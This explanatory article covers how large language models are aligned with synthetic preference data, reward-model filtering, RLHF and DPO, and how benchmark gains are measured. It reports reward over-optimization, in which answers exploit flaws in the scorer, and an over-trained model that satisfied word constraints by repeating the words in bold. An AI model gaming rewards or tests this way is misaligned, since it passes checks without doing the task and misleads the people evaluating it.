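# Synthetic preference data and reward-model filtering in the alignment of very large language models

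## How machine-written answers are scored, filtered and used in training

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. It can then continue any text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. The second phase, called post-training or alignment, trains the model to do these things, using good answers and comparisons between better and worse ones.

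Lambert recalls in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people at first supplied all the training prompts, answers and preference labels, because no model wrote or judged answers well enough. Models now produce most of this material, and what they produce is called synthetic data. A model can write far more answers than anyone needs, and many of them are poor, so developers filter them before training. The filter is usually a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt with an answer and outputs a score.

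Very large models here are those with more than about 300 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The best documented cases are Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Nemotron 3 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 405B, DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. Their recipes differ a good deal, but all use the same few operations.

### One prompt, eight answers

In this invented example, the policy, which is the language model being trained, writes eight answers to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon has phases." The answers differ because the policy draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary. The reward model then scores each answer.

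| Answer | Content | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, with a lamp and a ball as illustration | 2.6 |
| 2 | Correct, rather long | 2.1 |
| 3 | Fluent, but blames the Earth's shadow, which is false | 1.6 |
| 4 | Correct, dry | 1.3 |
| 5 | Correct, too technical for a child | 0.9 |
| 6 | Correct, but breaks off halfway | 0.2 |
| 7 | Explains eclipses instead | −0.4 |
| 8 | Declines to answer | −1.5 |

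A developer can use these scores in three ways. One is to set a threshold, say 1.0, and drop every answer below it. Answers 1 to 4 then enter the training set. This rule also removes any prompt that has no answer at or above the threshold, so it tends to leave fewer hard prompts in the set.

Another option is to keep only the best answer, number 1. Developers call this rejection sampling, or best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of answers drawn. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as ranking answers with a reward model, then training on the top ones, and adds that the literature documents the practical details poorly. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's account of an earlier model family, reports that as more answers were sampled, up to 100 per prompt, the highest score kept rising while the median stayed the same.

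The remaining use is to build a preference pair, a prompt with one answer marked as chosen and one as rejected. Here answer 1 would naturally be chosen and answer 8 rejected. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) studied this rule, pairing the best of N answers with the worst, with N = 64. The rule tends to select pairs that the scorer is least likely to misorder. They proved that if the scorer's estimated preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with many draws the pair is labelled correctly with probability at least 1 − 2ε. They also dropped pairs whose label fell below a confidence cut-off, and pairs with answers that the policy would rarely write. They used the remaining pairs to train a better reward model, but other groups have used such pairs to train the policy itself.

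For one of their datasets, Pace and colleagues followed an earlier convention and paired the highest-rated of four answers with a random one of the other three, rather than with the lowest-rated. The two answers are then closer in rating on average, so a model trained on them learns finer distinctions, but more of the labels are wrong.

Answer 3 is false but passes the threshold. The other two rules avoid it here only because a sound answer happened to score higher. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that the top-scoring one exploits a flaw in the scorer, a problem known as over-optimization.

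### How a reward model learns to score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. Meta's engineers took a trained chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model on comparisons in which people saw two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one.

To turn picks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write s(A) for the score of answer A and s(B) for that of answer B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

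P(A over B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = σ(s(A) − s(B))

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the gap between the scores counts. A gap of zero means 50%, a gap of 1.0 means 73%, and a gap of 2.0 means 88%. In the invented example, answer 1 leads answer 3 by 1.0, so about 73 people in 100 should prefer it. Its lead of 4.1 over answer 8 corresponds to 98%.

Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each pair, it reduces the loss −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1.0 higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1.0 lower, and the correction is larger in the second case.

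Touvron and colleagues report that the reward model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time on Meta's own test set for helpfulness. Agreement reached 80.7% when the annotator had called one answer "significantly better", but fell to 54.7%, only slightly better than chance, when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. A developer who builds pairs with small score gaps is therefore relying on the reward model mostly where it agrees least with annotators.

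The formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt has no effect on training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward models that differ only in this way as equivalent. A score of 1.0 on the Moon question therefore need not mean the same quality as 1.0 on a question about tax law. This is a problem for a single threshold applied across all prompts, but not for rejection sampling or pairing, which compare answers to the same prompt.

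In practice, reward scores can still have some absolute meaning. Touvron and colleagues asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward scores tracked the ratings well. They also treated an answer as unsafe if their safety reward model scored it below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. On their test set, this cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so most of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it missed nearly half of the unsafe ones.

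A regression model is trained on ratings instead of comparisons. Annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on several attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The model outputs one number per attribute, and training reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the annotators' ratings. The scale is absolute, and the developer decides afterwards how much weight to give each attribute. Answer 3 might get a 4 for clarity and a 0 for correctness. A minimum correctness score would remove it, whereas a single overall score can let the clarity make up for the error. In an early single-attribute example, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022, *Constitutional AI*) trained a language model with a squared-error loss to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation on a scale from 0 to 4.

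Two raters, or one rater on two days, may use the same rating scale differently. To keep ratings consistent, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, showed OpenAI's GPT-4 all four answers to a prompt at once and had it rate them. They then compared reward models trained on four separate marks per answer with reward models trained on one overall mark. Those trained on separate marks agreed with human choices 71.0% of the time on average, against 69.9% for the others, and led by about three points on one test set. GPT-4 gave the overall marks one answer at a time, so seeing the answers together may account for part of the difference.

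Both kinds of scorer output numbers without an explanation. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Where a program or a reference answer can show whether a response is correct, as with arithmetic or code, developers can use a verifier instead of a learned score.

### Three ways to train the policy

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the policy to reproduce given answers token by token. At each position the policy assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the sum of −log p over the answer's tokens. Meta left the prompt's tokens out of this sum when training Llama 2, so the model learned to write answers rather than prompts. After applying a threshold or rejection sampling, the developer runs SFT on the remaining answers without using their scores. Answer 4, which scored 1.3, therefore counts as much as answer 1, which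 scored 2.6, and the policy learns nothing from the discarded answers.

A model trained repeatedly on its own best answers can lose skills it had earlier. Touvron and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2's chat model only on the best answers from the previous version, and noticed that it became worse at rhyming in poems. They report that adding top answers from all earlier versions solved the problem, but they give no figures.

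Reinforcement learning uses the reward model throughout training. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. The slightly changed policy then writes new answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a language model usually gets one score for the whole answer, whereas reinforcement learning in a game may give a reward after every move.

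Left alone, this process would drive the policy towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = s(A) − β · log( π(A) / π₀(A) )

Here π(A) is the probability that the current policy gives to answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability under the starting model, or reference model. Suppose answer 1 scores 2.6, training has raised its log-probability by 30, and β is 0.01. The penalty is then 0.3 and the reward 2.3. The log term, averaged over answers from the policy, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Meta set β at 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and at 0.005 for those with 34 and 70 billion parameters. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is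 accurate, and preserves variety by stopping the policy from settling on one high-scoring answer.

Reinforcement learning is costly, because several large models have to run together and the policy must keep writing new text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same goal from a fixed set of preference pairs. Their argument runs as follows. For any reward s, one can write down the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective:

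π(A) = π₀(A) · exp(s(A)/β) / Z

Z is a sum over all possible answers to the prompt, which makes it hopeless to compute. Solving the equation for the reward gives s(A) = β · log( π(A) / π₀(A) ) + β · log Z. Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Since only the gap between two scores counts, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model at all:

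loss = −log σ( β · log( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) )

Training makes the chosen answer more probable than it was under the starting model, and the rejected one less probable, until the gap between the two changes is large. At first the policy is identical to the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the scaled gap is 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, which again corresponds to a probability of 73%, and the loss falls to 0.31. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

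The loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so it also falls if the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 5 while the rejected answer's drops by 15. Training can therefore make the model less likely to produce a good answer. The loss also ignores how far apart the two answers scored, so it treats answer 1 against answer 2, which are half a point apart, the same as answer 1 against answer 8. Reward-aware preference optimization, Nvidia's variant for Nemotron-4 340B, takes the size of the gap into account.

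*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train, because it needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. This holds for human-labelled pairs, but synthetic pipelines still need a way to choose the preferred answer in each pair, and they often use a reward model to do so before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, tested it only on sentiment control, summarization and short dialogue, with models of no more than 6 billion parameters.

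A fixed set of pairs becomes less representative of the policy's answers as the policy changes. Developers therefore prefer on-policy data, which are answers generated by the policy or a very recent version of it. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can also drop quickly on a newer policy's output, and Meta gathered fresh comparisons for each new version.

### Why developers turned to synthetic data

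The most obvious reason to collect preference labels from models instead of people is price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs at least $1, and sometimes more than $10, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent. Meta collected 1,418,091 human comparisons for Llama 2. At those rates, labeling that many comparisons would cost at least $1.4 million with people and less than $15,000 with a model.

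Meta stopped collecting human-written SFT examples after 27,540, partly because a check of 180 of them found that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators'. Meta moved its annotators from writing answers to comparing them.

Constitutional AI, at the end of 2022, was the first large step towards synthetic labels. Bai and colleagues gave a language model two answers to a provocative prompt and one of 16 written principles, and asked which answer was less harmful. This produced 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons for harmlessness, which they combined with 135,296 human ones for helpfulness to train a single reward model. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison was not quite even, because these crowdworkers were told to mark down evasive answers, while the people who produced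 the older labels had probably favoured them.

For Llama 2, released in July 2023, Meta trained reward models on human comparisons and used them to select among machine-written answers. It ran rejection sampling only on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained the smaller models on the selected answers. This is distillation in the loose sense now common, in which a weaker model is trained on the output of a stronger one.

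UltraFeedback, published in October 2023, used no human labels. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to rate every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The pool included strong and weak models from the same family so that a reward model could not simply learn to equate a certain style with quality. A 13-billion-parameter reward model trained only on these ratings agreed with human choices 66.8% of the time on average across four test sets, and adding human-labelled data raised this to 71.0%.

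In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert says that synthetic answers have largely replaced human-written ones for SFT, but that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while machine labels are consistent but biased. More data averages out noise but not a bias shared by every label, so the policy learns that bias.

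### What changes with size

A model's size can be measured by its total parameters, which are all the numbers it stores, or by its active parameters, which are those used for any one token. The two are the same in a dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, where every parameter helps produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component that sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Total parameters determine how much memory a model occupies, while active parameters roughly determine how much computation each token takes. Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about eleven times as much computation per token as DeepSeek-R1, even though it has fewer total parameters, and the difference adds up when a developer generates eight or 64 answers to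 every prompt.

For a small model, the simplest source of good training data is a larger model. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could learn from the 70-billion-parameter version, which had to learn from the best of its own answers. Lambert notes in his lecture that at the frontier there is no stronger model to distil from. A developer of a very large model can still distil from a rival's model of similar strength, where the licence allows it, or from specialist models it trains for single subjects. Otherwise the model generates its own training data, and the improvement has to come from selecting the best answers.

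Cost also limits what is known about these recipes. To measure what a filter contributes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without the filter. For Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter model, one step of PPO took about 330 seconds, and Meta ran 200 to 400 steps, so a single stage of training for a single version took 18 to 37 hours on a large cluster. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, argues that complete post-training at the frontier is moving out of reach for most researchers, much as pre-training did around the beginning of 2023. Controlled comparisons therefore come mostly from small models. Pace and colleagues reported that a round of West-of-N data raised reward-model accuracy by up to about 2.3 points, against roughly one point from doubling the human data, but their models had only 2 and 11 billion parameters. The larger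 is about a thirtieth the size of Nemotron-4 340B, and whether the ratio between the two gains holds at that scale is unknown.

Finally, the policy may become more capable than the model that judges it. Bai and colleagues argued for machine supervision on the condition that the supervisor's ability keeps pace with that of the model it supervises. Meta started its reward models from the chat model's weights for a related reason. If the policy and the reward model have learned different information, the reward model may favour invented facts that it cannot identify as false. Touvron and colleagues also found that larger reward models were generally more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. But a reward model as large as a 400-billion-parameter policy needs about as much memory as the policy itself, and it has to process every candidate answer. A verifier avoids the problem in mathematics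 and code, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Conversation, advice and creative writing have no such check, so the developer depends on a learned score even where the policy may be more capable than the reward model.

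## How gains in mathematics, code and conversation are measured

Being able to check answers with a program matters as much for measuring a model as for training it. Developers measure progress on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. In mathematics, a program usually compares the model's final answer with a key. In programming, it runs the model's code against tests. Conversational answers have no key or tests, so a second language model judges them.

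### Answer keys, tests and judges

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 grade-school word problems, each with a single number as its answer. MATH has 5,000 harder problems from school competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest that supplies another 30 questions each year, all with whole-number answers.

Marking can go wrong even with an answer key. If the key gives "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" and the model writes "all real numbers except −4", a program that compares the text will mark this correct answer wrong. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* when they built IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 short-answer problems from mathematical olympiads. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro find the final answer in each solution and decide whether it meant the same as the key. Gemini disagreed with human markers on only nine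 of 800 solutions.

HumanEval, the best-known programming benchmark, has 164 short Python tasks. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's first program passes every test. LiveCodeBench works the same way but keeps adding recent contest problems, so a developer can test a model on problems published after its training data was collected. IFEval tests instruction following with about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). A short program checks whether the answer meets each constraint, such as a word limit or a required format, but not whether the answer is otherwise any good.

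Three benchmarks are common for conversation. On MT-Bench, a judge model scores answers in two-turn conversations out of ten. On Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval (805 questions), the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval's judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

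Judges tend to prefer long answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much this matters by asking the same GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate was 22.9% with the first instruction and 64.3% with the second. To correct for length, they fitted a formula to the judge's past verdicts:

P(model preferred) = σ( model + φ · tanh(d) + question )

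The first term represents the tested model's quality relative to the baseline, and the last represents the question's difficulty. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choice. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length. After estimating the terms, Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and recalculated the win rate as if both answers had the same length.

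After the correction, the same model scored between 41.9% and 51.6%, depending on the instruction. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models the p-value was 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most places, which is consistent with their developers having gained points through length. The correction covers only length, and a judge may also be biased toward other features, such as lists.

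### How large a gain must be

A benchmark's questions are a sample from all the questions that it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies standard survey statistics to this sample. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, then

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Nemotron-4 340B scored 92.3% on GSM8K, according to Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). The standard error is √(0.923 × 0.077 / 1,319), or 0.73 points, and the interval is 1.4 points either way. On HumanEval the same model scored 73.2%, with an interval of almost 7 points either way.

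The last column of the table gives the smallest gain that would count as more than chance between two models scoring close to the figure shown, when only their total scores are known. It is √2 times the margin for one model because both scores are uncertain.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Margin for one model | Smallest clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65% | ±1.3 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 92.3% | ±1.4 | 2.0 |
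| IFEval | about 540 | 80% | ±3.4 | 4.8 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 60% | ±4.8 | 6.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 73.2% | ±6.8 | 9.6 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 80% | ±14 | 20 |

The formula is rough for a test as short as AIME, but it gives the right order of magnitude. For win rates it gives an upper limit of 3.5 points either way for AlpacaEval and 4.4 for Arena-Hard, because the judge's verdicts can fall between 0 and 1. By these figures, a four-point drop on HumanEval between two training stages, such as Nvidia reported for Nemotron-4 340B, may well be due to chance.

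A developer can measure a gain more precisely by comparing the two models question by question. Suppose, in an invented example, that the old model solves 120 of HumanEval's 164 problems and the new one 128, a gain of 4.9 points. Calculated from the totals alone, the margin of error on this gain is 9.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance. But if the models differ on only 12 problems, of which the new model solves ten and the old one two, the margin shrinks to 4.1 points and the gain is probably real. The other 152 problems don't favor either model. If the models differed on 40 problems, split 24 to 16, the gain would still be 4.9 points but the margin would be 7.5. This calculation requires the result on every question, and most model reports publish only totals.

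Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to have the model answer each question several times and average the results. This reduces the randomness in the answers, but not in the choice of questions. Miller works through a case in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds, however many answers are used. On a 30-question test with an average score of 50%, the margin of error would fall from 18 points to 13 with four answers, and never below 10.

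Miller advises against lowering the temperature until the model always gives the same answer, although this may take less compute. A question that the model would otherwise get right 60% of the time then counts as solved, and one at 40% as failed, which can make the total score less certain.

He also notes that reports on language models rarely include error bars. Meta's report on Llama 3 does include them, but he considers some too narrow, because several questions in a reading test may concern the same passage. Allowing for this tripled the standard error on one such test.

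Scores from repeated runs vary about as much as the formulas suggest. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports results for nine models that took the same mathematics tests 20 times, each time with a different seed (the number that starts the random draws). The standard deviation was between 5 and 15 points, and scores varied most on AIME 2024 and a similar 40-question contest. Averaging over several answers per question makes scores steadier, but they still vary. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered each AIME 2024 question eight times under each of three seeds and averaged 71.7%, 67.9% and 70.8%. Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that even two sets of five runs can differ, and that most published comparisons on AIME 2025 use a single run.

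All of this concerns one finished model, but training is also random, so a second run on the same data produces a somewhat different model. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents chose how to train a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviations across three runs with different seeds were mostly 1 to 3 points, but were 5.6 for one agent in mathematics and 6.9 for another in code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, changing the seed affected accuracy more than any change of data or recipe tested. Both models have far fewer than 300 billion parameters, and very large models may vary less.

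### Practising for the test

A gain can be well outside the margin of error and still be weak evidence of the skill that the benchmark is supposed to measure. GSM8K and MATH each have a training set and a test set, and Nvidia used prompts from both training sets in Nemotron-4 340B's preference data. It also built its instruction-following prompts from IFEval's templates. This is legitimate, since the test questions stay out of training, but the model trains on the same kinds of questions that are in the test.

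Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, introduced IFBench, a set of 300 prompts that tests models on 58 constraints not found in IFEval, such as writing two statements for every question. The 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

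The IFBench paper concludes that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 constraints. The gap between scores on the two benchmarks does not prove this by itself, because IFBench's constraints were deliberately chosen to be difficult. Better evidence comes from the paper's training experiments, in which 8-billion-parameter models were trained with reinforcement learning on 29 other constraints plus a varying number of IFEval's. Adding IFEval's constraints clearly raised the IFEval score but made less difference to the IFBench score. The numbers within a constraint also mattered, since a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that range.

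Training on the full set of constraints raised the model's score from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, which uses constraints the model had never seen. However, its AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When asked to find the best price for flowers while using certain words, one over-trained model just repeated the required words in bold type. Pyatkin and colleagues then gave extra reward to answers that a general reward model also scored highly. AlpacaEval recovered to 31.6%, but IFBench fell to 30%, losing most of its gain. IFEval was 86.1% after this change, so reporting only IFEval would have shown a clear improvement in both cases.

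The Allen Institute for AI guarded against such effects in Tülu 3 by holding out some benchmarks during development. Measuring how training in one category changes performance in the others is a separate problem.

### Leaked questions and wrong keys

Test questions can also enter the training data by accident, because people copy public benchmarks across the web. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer that it could not work out. To make this less likely, Luong and colleagues reworded the olympiad problems in IMO-AnswerBench, changed names and numbers, and sometimes turned a problem into an equivalent one that looks quite different. Every model they tested scored lower on the altered problems than on the originals. Memorization probably explains part of the drop, but some changes, such as added irrelevant details, also made the problems harder.

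Keeping part of the test secret gives a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation, does this with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems in four tiers. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it, including 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro on the shared and secret parts. On Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant.

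A benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. MT-Bench gives its judge reference answers for 30 questions in reasoning, mathematics and coding, and Nvidia found that 13 of them were incorrect. Scores on the corrected version were on average 0.8 points lower out of ten, which is more than the 0.57-point gap between Nemotron-4 340B (8.22) and GPT-4 (8.79) on that version. Part of the drop may come from the judge, since Nvidia used GPT-4 Turbo and the original benchmark used an earlier GPT-4. Either way, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

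### Judges that favour their own students

Synthetic data adds another bias. If a model writes the training answers and the same model, or a closely related one, later judges the trained model's answers, it may favor those that resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this bias in *Preference Leakage*.

One study took 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. It then trained a separate copy of the same pre-trained model on each set of answers, so the resulting students differed only in their teacher. Finally, it compared the students in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, with each teacher in turn as judge.

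On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o chose its own student over Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, but Gemini chose GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini chose its own student in 63.2% of comparisons and GPT-4o chose Gemini's student in 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%. It would be zero if each student had the same win rate under both judges.

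| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B as student | Qwen-2.5-14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The table gives averages over both benchmarks. Li and colleagues read them as evidence that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. There was almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, Gemini again showed the strongest bias towards its own students and Llama the weakest. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on the judge.

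The bias also depends on how closely the judge and teacher are related. The average score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judge was a different model from the teacher's series, such as GPT-4 Turbo judging a student of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% when the judge came from an older series by the same company. Mixing in answers written by humans or other models reduced the bias roughly in proportion, with no threshold share of synthetic data below which it disappeared.

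The judges did about as well as guessing at identifying answers from their own students. But a small classifier trained for the task assigned 82.4% of answers to the right student, so the answers did contain recognisable traces of the teachers. In another test, Li and colleagues had a separate model rewrite the answers to remove either their style or their formatting. For the GPT-4o and Gemini pair, each change cut the leakage score by about half, from 17.5% to 9.0% and 9.8%.

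The comparison of training methods is the most relevant result for a pipeline built on preference pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gave a leakage score of 23.6%, against 5.2% for DPO. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pairs leads to less memorisation. The score may also be lower because the teachers in the DPO experiment only chose between answers that other models had written, so the students never saw the teachers' own text. A developer who uses a model only to rank answers may therefore face a lower risk of leakage than one who trains on its text.

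Leakage was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics questions, and larger for writing and programming, so a conversation benchmark is more exposed to it than an arithmetic one. All the student models were small, and the smallest tended to show the most leakage, so the effect may be weaker in a very large model. Nobody has repeated the experiment at that size.

### How quickly mathematics tests wear out

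Benchmarks also stop separating good models from better ones when both get almost everything right, a point called saturation. In 2024, Nemotron-4 340B got only about 100 GSM8K questions wrong. By late 2025, Luong and colleagues described GSM8K, MATH and AIME as close to saturation. IFEval has also approached saturation, with models of only 2 billion parameters scoring above 80%.

FrontierMath was expected to remain difficult for longer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's strongest model in late 2025, solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. A second run also solved six, bringing the total across both runs to eight different problems. In the first half of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a score of 98% and claimed that its new model saturates the tier. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set in June,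 so the last figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the correction cannot account for a rise of 60 points.

One alternative is to grade the whole argument instead of the final answer. A model can guess a short answer or reach it by faulty reasoning, and olympiad problems often have no short answer. Luong and colleagues therefore added IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems that require a full proof. Experts grade each proof from 0 to 7, as in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

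The same models scored very differently on the two tests in 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.8% on the short-answer test but only 3.8% on the harder half of the proof test. Kimi K2 scored 45.8% and 7.1%. Google's own Gemini Deep Think led both tests, with 80.0% and 65.7%. A training recipe that rewards only correct final answers could raise short-answer scores considerably without teaching a model to write a sound proof.

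Newer models have improved on these figures, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems. No one has a solution to such problems beforehand, so none can leak, but there is also no answer key to mark against. Proofs are also slow and expensive to mark. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader that reads the proof together with a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its marks correlated well with the experts' marks, but the team still used human marks for its main results because it did not yet trust a model to judge a proof on its own.

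## Nemotron-4 340B: alignment on data that was over 98% synthetic

Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024 as three models that anyone can download: a base model that has only been pre-trained, a reward model, and an instruct model that is the finished assistant. All three are dense models with about 340 billion parameters. The licence allows other developers to train models on the models' output, and Nvidia promoted the family largely as a source of synthetic data.

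According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, people annotated only about 20,000 of the examples used in alignment, half for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and half for the reward model and preference training. Models produced over 98% of the data for fine-tuning and preference training. Nvidia used about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 examples of other tasks for SFT, then 160,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) and 300,000 for reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), its own variant of DPO. The 20,000 annotated examples equal 1.4% of that 1.46 million total, which is consistent with the 98% figure. They don't account for all the human work, since many prompts came from real chatbot users, and people wrote the problems and answer keys in GSM8K and MATH.

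### HelpSteer2 and the reward model

The reward model was trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of 10,000 examples that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) built at Nvidia. They took over 95% of the prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and discarded ChatGPT's replies. They also removed prompts that contained code, because their annotators had no programming expertise. They sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics and drew evenly from each. Every prompt received two answers from different sources. Nvidia's own models wrote 86% of the answers, Mixtral 8x7B (an open model from the French company Mistral AI) wrote 8%, and people wrote the other 6%.

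About 1,000 annotators in the United States rated the answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best. If these still differed by more than two points, they dropped the prompt. In total, they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations, which left 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

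Annotators' agreement on helpfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.465 at the start to 0.706 after clearer instructions and stricter quality control, and to 0.791 after the last round of filtering. Some of that last gain is automatic, because removing answers on which annotators disagree raises the measured agreement. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.428.

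The five attributes partly overlap. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so annotators seldom rated a wrong answer as helpful. Verbosity, however, had a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so a model trained on these ratings can learn that a long answer is not necessarily a good one.

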